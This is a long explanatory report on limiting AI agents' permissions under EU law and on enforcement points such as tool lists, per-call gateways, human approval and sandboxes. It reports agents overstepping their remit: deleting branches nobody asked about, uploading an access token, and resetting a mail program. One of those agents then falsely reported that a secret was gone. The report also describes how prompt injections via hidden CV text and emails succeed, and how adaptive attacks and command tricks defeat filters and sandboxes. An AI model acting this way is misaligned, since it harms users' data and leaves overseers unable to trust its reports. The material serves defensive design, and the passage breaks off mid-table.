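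Suppose the recruitment agent has to read interview slots from an old calendar system that issues only one kind of credential, with full rights to read, write and delete. The provider could keep that credential in a small intermediary program that accepts only read requests, so the agent would never hold it. The documentation would explain why the provider chose this design.

The principle is less useful to a provider that wants to keep a broad permission. Prompt injection has no complete remedy inside the model, so a provider can plausibly argue that a perfect filter is unattainable, but it would find it much harder to argue that it can't remove a delete tool nobody needs. A written instruction to the model is not a convincing substitute for removing the tool.

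Under Principle 4, no set of measures can eliminate all risk, and the aim is proportionate mitigation in line with the state of the art. The draft thus keeps the flexibility of Article 15(5), and an authority could still disagree with a provider about whether an alternative was good enough. Under Principle 1, providers may apply the standard to systems that are not high-risk, so the developer of an ordinary email assistant could use it voluntarily.

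### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Annex I requires these products to protect against unauthorised access through suitable mechanisms, such as authentication and access management. The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and record whether and how this requirement applies.

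This duty explicitly requires access control, but not quite least privilege. Authentication keeps out anyone without a valid credential, but a hijacked agent has one, so the service that checks it will accept it, just as the Tymshare operating system accepted the compiler's licence. The manufacturer's general duty to minimise the impact of incidents is a better basis for limiting what a valid credential permits. That duty applies through the risk assessment, so the case for removing a permission again depends on how much harm the permission could do.

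Article 12 connects this law to the AI Act. A product that is also a high-risk AI system is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 under three conditions:

- The product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes, such as those for handling vulnerabilities, meet the requirements in Part II.
- The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

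Nannini and colleagues write too broadly that compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act "substitutes" for compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. They mention the two parts of Annex I but leave out the declaration. Without that last condition, a manufacturer could secure its product against ordinary intrusions, say nothing about manipulated inputs, and claim to have satisfied Article 15.

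According to a recital on Article 12, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider the kinds of attack that Article 15(5) covers, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The provider of the recruitment agent therefore has to deal with the hidden instruction in the CV whichever law it starts from. Under Article 12, the provider doesn't have to demonstrate the same protection twice, but the level of protection is not lowered.

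The article also does not cover the accuracy and robustness requirements, so a provider cannot rely on it to show adequate precautions against an agent's own mistakes.

Many agents may be unable to use this route. Nannini and colleagues caution that an agent offered purely as a web service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act unless it is part of distributable software or connected hardware. The Act covers cloud processing when the manufacturer develops it, or has it developed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If employers installed a recruitment agent as a desktop program, the Act would cover the manufacturer's own servers, but it might not cover the same agent in a browser tab. The employer's mail service would normally be outside the Act in both cases, because the agent's manufacturer is not responsible for the service's design. Larger cloud companies have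 security duties under the NIS2 Directive, but it regulates how organisations manage risk and has no equivalent of Article 12.

According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. The AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems, including recruitment agents, apply from 2 December 2027.

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The first appeared on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out generic principles for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning, and more than 30 more are in preparation. The general technical standards, which cover authentication and access control among other subjects, matter most for permissions. Nannini and colleagues give 30 October 2027 as the deadline for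 most of them, about six weeks before the law applies in full.

Even when complete, these standards will not be designed for agents. Nannini and colleagues found that the general standards do not address prompt injection or privilege escalation through chains of tools. They found no standard for AI agents among the planned product-specific standards, and the group responsible for browsers had agreed to exclude those with agent functions.

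Neither set of standards, therefore, fully covers an agent's access rights. The committees working on the Cyber Resilience Act deal with access control but not with models that outsiders can manipulate, while the committee behind prEN 18282 deals with such models but leaves conventional security to others. Nannini and colleagues found no formal coordination between the committees and no published comparison of their requirements. Until someone publishes one, each provider has to work out for itself how a rule about access rights should change when a language model holds those rights.

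### Standards without a presumption

ISO/IEC 27090, an international document on the cybersecurity of AI systems, addresses the problem more directly. It reached the final draft stage in March 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that the threats it covers include prompt injection and privilege escalation through tool chains. CEN-CENELEC adapt the European text's definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. But the document is guidance and contains no testable requirements, so a provider cannot demonstrate compliance by following it. An agent's provider can use it mainly as a list of threats to consider.

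ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has produced EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI. Its provision on permissions is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle than anything in the other documents. Under that provision, an AI system should receive only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and developers and operators should assess the risks of granting them. The standard applies to AI systems in general, whether or not they are high-risk.

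Nannini and colleagues do not list EN 304 223 among the standards under the Commission's request for the AI Act, and they note that it has a different legal basis from prEN 18282. Following it does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 15. A provider could still cite it as evidence of good practice, and an authority could ask why a provider had ignored it. The rule therefore has some practical effect, particularly if prEN 18282 turns out to contain nothing as direct.

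### Whether the standard will arrive in time

The enquiry on prEN 18282, a CEN-CENELEC draft, opened on 7 May 2026 and closed in July. iTeh's catalogue lists a planned publication date of 12 January 2027 but no vote result. It also marks the draft as "not harmonized", so the draft has no legal effect at present. To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed six of their most delayed AI drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote, with completion planned for the last quarter of 2026, slightly before the January date.

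The Commission could take considerably longer to cite prEN 18282. EN 18286 completed its enquiry in January 2026, and the Commission cited it about nine months later, in October. At the same pace, the Commission would cite prEN 18282 around April 2027, well before the requirements for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027. For the Cyber Resilience Act's standards, however, Nannini and colleagues expect six to twelve months between publication and a confirmed presumption of conformity. If prEN 18282 took that long, the Commission would cite it between July 2027 and January 2028, possibly after the requirements begin.

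A company that plans to sell a recruitment agent in December 2027 has to choose the agent's tools and credentials well before then. It can use the draft for orientation, as Nannini and colleagues recommend, but it has to justify each permission against the wording of Article 15(5) itself.

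## Why are instructions to the model not enough?

A rule in the model's instructions is the easiest way to stop a recruitment agent from emailing applicants' files to strangers. The rule usually works, but it only makes the action less likely. Attackers who can keep trying have found ways around written rules in every model they have tested at scale.

### Why a model follows instructions at all

A language model has no mechanism that forces it to follow instructions, whereas an operating system can enforce a file permission because its code offers no other route to the file. The model calculates which text is likely to come next, given all the text so far, and training makes the likely continuation usually one that follows instructions. Applications put markers around the application developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls, and the model is trained to give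 the developer's instructions more weight. However, the markers reach the model in the same stream as everything else, and their influence depends on what the model learned in training, so other text in the stream can outweigh them.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection "a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug". The same weakness affects statements about who is in charge. A developer can name the agent's owner in the instructions, but the model cannot verify by itself that a message comes from that person.

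In one study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, using the models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and an unrestricted command line. Each agent had text files that specified who its owner was and how it should behave, and it could edit those files.

The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry, and an agent he had no authority over gave him a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number and the owner's bank details. The refusal depended on how the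 request was worded, whereas a check on the researcher's access rights would have treated both requests the same way.

Two of the agents had the same owner and used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. When a researcher separately asked each of them to move a file, one refused and the other complied. Such inconsistency is normal for a learned tendency, because small differences in the preceding text can change the result. An access rule that gave different answers to the same request from the same person would be considered broken.

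Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples and gave the agents far more access than a careful company would. Their results establish that these failures happen with capable models, but not how often.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports how often participants in a competition got AI agents to violate their deployment rules. The security company Gray Swan hosted the competition on its platform in March and April 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories sponsored it. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated scenarios with 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model eventually failed on every type of violation the organisers had defined.

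In one scenario, a shopping agent's instructions listed its user's age as 14, so selling him a gun was illegal. Participants still got Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models in the competition, to buy him one. If the shop's software had checked the age on the account against the type of product, it would have rejected the order no matter what the model produced.

Attacks hidden in outside material had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, at 36.8% against 4.2%. This is a particular problem for agents, which must read outside material and take actions to be useful.

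The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attempt, the attacks caused between 20% and 60% of the violations, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they caused close to 100% for most models. A beginner would do worse, because these attacks had all worked before. But attackers can copy each other, and the results suggest that many attacks transfer from one model to another. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

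A follow-up competition tested newer models under a stricter definition of success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that revealed nothing unusual. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios and scoring differed from the first competition's, so the lower rates do not measure progress. Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for.

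In one of these scenarios, a marketing email causes an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A read-only credential would stop the assistant from marking the message as read, because that changes the mailbox, but it would not stop the assistant from leaving the message out of the summary. The user is unlikely to notice either action, which weakens the argument that people will catch what the model misses.

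### Adding defences to the model

Many developers have tried to make models follow the right instructions more reliably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Most of the designers had reported near-zero attack success rates, often after testing against a fixed list of known attacks.

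Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt. A program generated an attack, checked how close it came to succeeding, revised it and tried again. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand. The table shows the results of the automated attacks on five kinds of protection against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
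| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Four separate detectors | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and looks for matching tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

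The first two defences had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. A provider that reports only such a test has therefore shown very little about how well its defence would resist a determined attacker.

The detectors filter either the untrusted text before it reaches the agent or the agent's output. Their position resembles that of an enforcement point, but most of those in the study are small language models trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. Like the agent, they rely on learned patterns, and an attacker can search for wording that gets past both. Anderson's requirement that people be able to fully analyse and test the checking mechanism rules out such a filter for the same reason it rules out the agent's model.

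Many of the successful attacks resembled ordinary office messages, such as a note that company policy requires an extra step before a meeting can be moved. Whether such a note is genuine depends on facts about the company that a filter does not have. A stricter filter would also block genuine notes. Adding more filters did not solve the problem, but Nasr and colleagues still recommend them as a limited part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

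In the experiments, the attacker had ample computing power and could see each detector's confidence score, which a real service might hide. The results therefore show that the defences can be beaten, but they do not measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

AI laboratories have since made their models much harder to hijack. They publish test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows that attacks on a browser agent had a success rate of 31.5% without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5, released in July, succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts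 succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks written by an automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time. These figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's because the tests were different.

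Both companies have since released stronger models, so current rates may be lower. OpenAI says new training methods made GPT-6 Astra, its September model, significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also says about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a score of zero for prompt injection. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence).

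A low rate also means less when an attacker can retry. Each CV sent to a recruitment agent is an attempt, and one person can submit CVs under many names, or to many employers that use the same agent. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in the others. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

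1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attack attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. That chance exceeds 50% by the 139th attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 3.77% | 31.9% | 97.9% | almost 100% |

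These figures illustrate the effect of retrying and are not forecasts of break-ins. The laboratories' rates come from test environments with attacks designed to be difficult, as TechRepublic notes about OpenAI's. Real attempts are also not independent of one another.

Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how much the lack of independence matters. VentureBeat reports from the model's February 2026 system card that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, both without safeguards. Independent attempts would have reached 79% after eight and practically 100% long before the 200th. The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. An average of 17.8% can combine tasks where almost any attack works with tasks where the same attacker fails repeatedly.

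Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Attackers learn from failed attempts, as the adaptive attacks on published defences showed, and they can reuse an attack that works once. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to models from several companies. An employer that receives few applications could therefore face an attack that someone has already refined on another employer's agent.

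Injection rates also depend on the agent's environment. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts against the same Opus 4.6 model failed, even without safeguards. A rate for the model alone is therefore weak evidence of how a recruitment agent will perform. A provider that wants to cite an injection rate as evidence of security should measure it over many attempts, with an adaptive attacker and the tools its own agent will have.

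### Damage without an attacker

Instructions can also fail when nobody is trying to subvert them. The security vendor Penligent describes several incidents that Anthropic disclosed from its own use of coding agents. In one, an agent deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same software) from a shared code repository after misjudging how much the user wanted deleted. Another agent uploaded a GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

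Anthropic attributed these incidents to models taking more initiative than their users intended. The agent that deleted the branches had permission to delete work that nobody had asked it to touch. Another written rule, such as "delete only what the user means", would have depended on the same judgement that had failed. If the agent's credential had covered only the branches involved in the task, the repository would have rejected the other deletions.

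Asking the user to approve each action is a common safeguard against such mistakes, but Anthropic found that users approved 93% of the requests. People who approve nearly every request soon stop reading them carefully.

In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent caused damage while trying to work around a missing tool. A researcher who was not the owner asked the agent to delete an email containing a secret, but it had no tool for deleting email. Under repeated pressure, and after asking for confirmation, it used its other access to reset its mail program, so the owner could not use the agent for email until he reinstalled the software. The agent wrongly reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the mail provider's server. The missing tool protected the message, but the agent could still do damage because it had broad access to its own machine.

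### What training and filters do better

Relying on the model is more defensible than these failures suggest. Safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5% of attempts. A company that receives a few clumsy attacks a year may never see one succeed, and it gets this protection without anticipating every harmful action.

Models can also judge meaning, which a permission check cannot do. A mail service can verify that a recruitment agent may write to an applicant, but not whether the agent's rejection is insulting or based on the wrong CV. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent shared storage with its mail server and could alter stored messages, so the model's judgement was the only protection against tampering. A researcher repeatedly urged the agent to change a bank account number in one of the messages, and it refused each time. Another agent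 rejected more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake administrator commands.

These successes are real but hard to generalise. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one found a method that worked. Someone who stopped testing a day earlier would have recorded the agent as secure.

Companies give employees access to files and bank accounts, but they limit what each employee can open and spend because some will be deceived, for example by fraudulent emails. An AI agent needs similar limits even if its model is deceived less often than a person. Unlike employees, who differ from each other, thousands of agents may run on one model, so a single successful text can work against many of them at once. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

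Training and filters lower *p* in the formula, while a permission limit sets it to zero for the actions it covers, so those actions stay blocked however often the attacker tries. This holds only if the software that enforces the limit works correctly and the agent has no other route to the same result, such as a command line. The limit doesn't affect how the agent uses its remaining permissions.

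A provider can therefore rely on instructions to tell a well-functioning model its task, on training to make it resist most attempts to change that task, and on filters to catch common attacks. But none of these is reliable enough to prevent misuse of a permission when even one misuse would be intolerable. Sending applicants' files to outside addresses would be such a misuse, so the recruitment agent's email software should block it. For the rankings themselves, the provider has to depend on the model's resistance to hidden instructions and on people who check the results.

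## Where can an agent's actions be checked and refused?

Software could refuse a tool call at several points between the model's request and its effect. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) compare six of these points in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and find a recurring trade-off. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but an action may reach its target by a route that avoids the check. A check close to the data is harder to avoid, but can often confirm only that the credential is valid. They recommend using several checks together. A developer first has to decide what those checks should allow.

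### A formula for an agent's permissions

The basic rule is

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

*E* is the set of privileges the agent effectively holds during a task. *U* is the set its user holds, *A* is the largest set the organisation allows this agent to use for anyone, and *T* is the set the current task needs. The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a privilege is in *E* only if it is also in *U*, *A* and *T*.

*U* keeps an employee from using the agent to open records she isn't allowed to see herself. *A* matters most when the user is senior, because it blocks actions the organisation doesn't want to leave to software, even if the user could perform them by hand. A ceiling stays the same for every task, though. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an engineering department's agent, which has the same ceiling when it summarises a short text file as when it investigates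 a fault in a live system. *T* varies with the task.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, already combines permissions in a similar way. Where three kinds of policy apply to one account, AWS allows a request only if all three allow it, which it calls the intersection of the policies. One exception, according to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, is that a ceiling that merely omits a permission does not remove it if the resource's own policy grants it directly to a named user. Developers should therefore test what the combined rules permit, because the result may differ from the intended intersection.

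An invented employer has 40 open vacancies and 3,000 CVs. One recruiter is responsible for 12 of the vacancies, which have 900 CVs between them. She asks the recruitment agent to score the 80 CVs for a warehouse manager's job, invite the five best applicants to an interview, and include the salary range in the invitation. Nannini and colleagues place agents of this kind under point 4(a) of Annex III, so the agent is high-risk.

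| Action | Recruiter's rights (U) | Agent's ceiling (A) | Task's needs (T) | Effective permissions (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read CVs | 12 vacancies, 900 CVs | Any open vacancy | One vacancy, 80 CVs | 80 CVs |
| Save scores | 12 vacancies | Any open vacancy | One vacancy | One vacancy |
| Delete applications | 12 vacancies | None | None | None |
| Send email | Any address, any attachment | Applicants and employees, no attachments | Applicants for this vacancy | Applicants for this vacancy, no attachments |
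| Read salary ranges | None | Any open vacancy | One vacancy | None |

The last row shows that *E* can be smaller than what the task needs. The recruiter has no access to salary ranges, so the agent has none while it works for her, and someone with access has to supply the figure. If a developer fixed the failed task by letting the agent read salary ranges regardless of the user, the agent would become a confused deputy, and any recruiter could use it to get ranges she has no access to herself.

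The email row is more specific than "may send email" because permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. The agent needs to read CVs and write to applicants, but it has no reason to send one applicant another's CV. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that permission to open a document need not include permission to transmit it.

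### The list of tools

The application sets the first limit on an agent's actions when it sends the model its list of tools, before the model requests anything. The recruitment agent gets tools for reading a CV, saving a score and sending an email, but none for deleting an application.

A short list of tools prevents some mistakes as well as attacks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. They could not have done so if the developer had offered only tools with the necessary privileges.

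The simplest short list is a read-only interface, which offers operations that retrieve data and none that change or send it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, by their effects. Forty-four only read the user's own data, such as mail, calendars and bank records, and 24 change something or act on the outside world. The remaining tool fetches web pages. It can send data out, even though it seems only to read, because the agent chooses the web address it requests. If a hidden instruction makes the agent request a page whose address ends in another applicant's phone number, the website's owner can find the number in the server's log.

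In that auditing system, the 44 local reading tools skip most of the checks, on the reasoning that an injected read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. This is sensible when the user is allowed to see everything the agent can read, but it fails when several people share the agent, because its answer may disclose a colleague's records to the person asking.

A tool list cannot prevent misuse of the tools on it. The recruitment agent needs the email tool, but listing it does not restrict who may receive the messages.

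### A check on each call

To limit how an agent uses a tool, software has to check the arguments of each call. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for such a check in the agent-building software LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them let the developer choose which tools are available, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are permitted. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, a predetermined tool call redirected the shop's income to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call because the tool existed and the account number had the right format.

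Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, refused the identical call. It applies these rules in order:

1. Refuse the call if the operator's policy does not list the tool.
2. Refuse it if a restricted argument, such as an account number, has a value that is not on the operator's list.
3. For a payment, refuse it unless the amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. For actions that must not happen twice, refuse the call unless trusted software has supplied a unique code that identifies it.
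5. Allow what remains, and treat any error along the way as a refusal.

This is default denial, the modern form of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. It is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of ScopeGate checked only whether a payment was greater than the ceiling, so it allowed a payment of NaN ("not a number"), a special value that is never greater than anything. The corrected version refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was told the reason for each refusal. These were small tests by the program's author, and they give little assurance against a determined attacker. But the program was short enough for one person to find and fix the NaN bug, which is what Anderson wanted from a reference monitor.

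For the recruitment agent, the important arguments are the folder it reads from and the recipient it writes to. The check would compare the recipient with the addresses of the 80 applicants. Those addresses should come from the accounts through which people applied, because if the software copied them from the CVs, an applicant could add a stranger's address by typing it into their CV.

Sometimes a rule depends on a value that is unknown when the task starts. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and only an email names the payee. Trident sets a template for the rule (for instance, one payment to a supplier already on file) before the agent reads the email, and fills in the name later. A model can select and narrow a template, but it cannot write a new one or broaden an existing one.

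In March 2026, AWS released a commercial product that checks each call an agent makes to its remote tools (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway sits between the agent and the tools. Once a developer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. It also omits from the model's tool list any tool that the rules would always block.

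The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the agent may apply a bulk discount only if the customer has platinum status, orders at least 50 items and is not buying limited editions. The customer's status comes from a signed token the model cannot alter. The quantity and product types come from the model's tool call, so the gateway can only check the values the model supplies. This check is enough if the discount tool acts on exactly those values. If the model leaves "limited edition" out of the product types and the tool doesn't look up the products itself, the gateway will approve a discount the rule was meant to prevent.

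Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so other software can analyse its rules mathematically. In an AWS example, someone rewrites an exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 limited-edition items. The new rule permits an order of 73 items that the old one blocked, and the analysis reports it as more permissive even though its wording looks stricter. This analysis would help a provider who changes an agent's rules after launch and has to know whether the agent's permissions have grown.

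AWS also lets administrators describe a rule in ordinary English, which a language model translates into Cedar. Mellafe Zuvic would not allow this, because he requires that no part of a policy come from any model's output, even when the policy is written in advance. His requirement is probably too strict for a rule that an administrator reads before using it. But the administrator has to check that the rule matches what was intended, because the mathematical analysis looks for logical errors, such as rules that conflict or permit everything. It cannot detect that "applicants" should have been "applicants for this vacancy".

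The gateway applies its rules only to calls that pass through it. If a developer connects a tool directly to the agent, the gateway cannot check or refuse calls made over that connection.

### Limits that depend on earlier actions

A series of calls can be harmful even if each is acceptable. OWASP recommends keeping a ledger of what an agent has done in a session and blocking further steps once the total exceeds a limit. Cedar cannot count by itself, so other software has to keep this record. The recruitment agent needs to send five invitations, so the email tool could stop after five. But a single message could carry 80 files, so the developer has to count whatever could do the damage, such as the number of CVs that leave the system.

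A rate limit reduces the scale of an attack and gives people time to notice it. It does not stop an individual bad action, and it is a crude way to control what an agent learns from many permitted requests. Surapani and colleagues reviewed ten families of security mechanism and found that each limits this accumulation of knowledge only partly or not at all.

Permissions can also tighten during a task. OWASP advises removing an agent's tools for writing, sending and reading sensitive data as soon as the agent reads untrusted outside text. A coding agent could follow this rule and only occasionally lose a tool it needs. The recruitment agent would lose its email tool before it had invited anyone, because every CV is untrusted text.

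A developer can resolve this by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the agent reads the CVs and saves scores but cannot send anything. In the second, a new session receives the five applicants' reference numbers, but no CV text, and sends the invitations. A hidden instruction in a CV can still influence the scores, but it never reaches the session that sends email.

### Approval by a person

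The software can hold irreversible actions until a person approves them. Surapani and colleagues suggest three levels of control. Low-risk reads require a narrow credential and a log of the agent's actions, and medium-risk operations require a check at the server. Messages to outsiders, payments, deletions and permission changes require a person's approval each time.

An approval adds one action to what the task allows, but it should not let a user give the agent rights she lacks. For example, a recruiter who cannot see salaries should not gain access to them by clicking "approve". Trident similarly lets an approved call exceed the agent's ceiling but not an outer policy that approval cannot change.

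In Anthropic's figures, users approved 93% of requests, which shows the weakness of human approval as a safeguard. Surapani and colleagues consider the question "Allow this action?" inadequate because it doesn't tell the person what authority they are giving the agent. They propose showing the operation, the recipient and other arguments, the kinds of data involved and the documents that influenced the request, and letting the person edit or narrow the action as well as accept or refuse it. A recruiter who reads "send 80 attachments to an address outside the company" is likely to refuse, but she is less likely to read the request carefully if it is her fortieth that afternoon.

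The software also has to recognise which actions need approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent Codex always asks for approval before it calls an outside tool whose maker has labelled it destructive. An unlabelled tool that deletes data would not trigger this rule. Codex can also send approval requests to a second model instead of the user. This reduces interruptions, but it replaces a person's judgement with another learned filter, and adaptive attackers have beaten most such filters in tests.

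### The credential and the service

After a call passes the gateway, the tool presents a credential to the service that holds the data. The credential's scope also limits calls that bypass the gateway. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, even as agents become more capable.

But most scopes are broad. A credential for sending email usually covers every recipient, because the mail service defines scopes by operation and has no scope for "applicants for the warehouse job". Surapani and colleagues find the same limitation in large cloud companies' permission systems. These systems can restrict which operations an agent calls, but the credential does not record which user's task justifies the call. How much information about the user's task reaches the service depends on how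 employers issue credentials to agents and how one agent passes authority to another.

The service's own access control is the last check before the data. It can look up facts that a gateway may not have, such as which recruiter is responsible for which vacancy, and it applies to every request regardless of the route. If a mistake in the gateway's rules let the recruitment agent request any CV, the applicant database would still refuse requests for CVs from the 28 vacancies that belong to other recruiters. This works only if each request identifies the recruiter, so it fails if the agent uses one account for everybody.

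The service an agent calls usually has no information about the user's task. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant that reads a meeting invitation containing a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check in the software that runs the agent can refuse the email without identifying the invitation as an attack, because the user asked only for a summary of her meetings. The mail service receives a valid credential and an outside address, and with that information it can either block all outside email or let this message through.

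### Code that the agent runs

When a tool runs code, as the email agent's command line does, it is hard to predict from the tool's name what a call will do. Checking the arguments helps only a little more, because the program is itself an argument that the model wrote, and no procedure can determine what every possible program will do when it runs. A check can search the program's text for forbidden commands, but the same command can be written in many ways, so the search can miss some.

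The documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows that matching commands by their text is hard. A setting that names the program "docker" does not match a script that starts docker internally, or docker called by its full file path. Assigning a variable before an ordinary command can change which program runs. The agent can also split an action into two permitted steps by writing a script with its editing tool and then running it with an allowed command.

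Code can also bypass the gateway. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can use the files, credentials and network connections available in its environment. Suppose the recruitment agent has a code tool for calculating average scores. If a program run with that tool finds a mail credential on the same machine and uses it, the gateway's rule about recipients has no effect. The agent's real ceiling in the formula is then everything the machine can reach, whatever list the developer wrote for *A*.

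The limit therefore has to apply to the running program, not its text. A sandbox does this through the operating system, which handles every attempt by a program to open a file or network connection and can refuse it. In Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands and any programs they start can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and places the user adds. Their network traffic goes through a separate program that checks each destination against a list of permitted domains, which starts empty. Anthropic says the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

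Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools and its connectors to other services run outside it under ordinary permission rules. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless an administrator has configured it to stop. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside, although an administrator can turn this off. A company that relies on the sandbox to satisfy a legal requirement would have to change these defaults.

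Codex has stricter defaults, under which commands have no network access and can write only within the current project. In OpenAI's cloud version, the software can use secret keys while setting up the environment but removes them before the agent starts work, so an injected program has none to steal.

Network rules also have gaps. Anthropic warns that allowing access to a large site such as GitHub can let data out, because anyone can have an account there. Anthropic's filter also relies on the domain name the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic by default, so a program may be able to disguise its destination. Anthropic adds that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read. The safest sandbox for the recruitment agent's calculations would contain only the 80 scores, with no credentials and no network access. A malicious program could still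 produce wrong averages there, but it would have no CVs to steal and no way to send data out.

### One CV with a hidden instruction

Suppose one of the 80 CVs contains an instruction in white text to email all applicants' files to an outside address, and the model follows it. The agent works in a single session and has a general email tool. It tries to collect all 3,000 CVs and then tries to send them.

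| Enforcement point | Reading all 3,000 CVs | Emailing the files to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Does not stop it, since the task needs the reading tool | Does not stop it, since the task needs the email tool |
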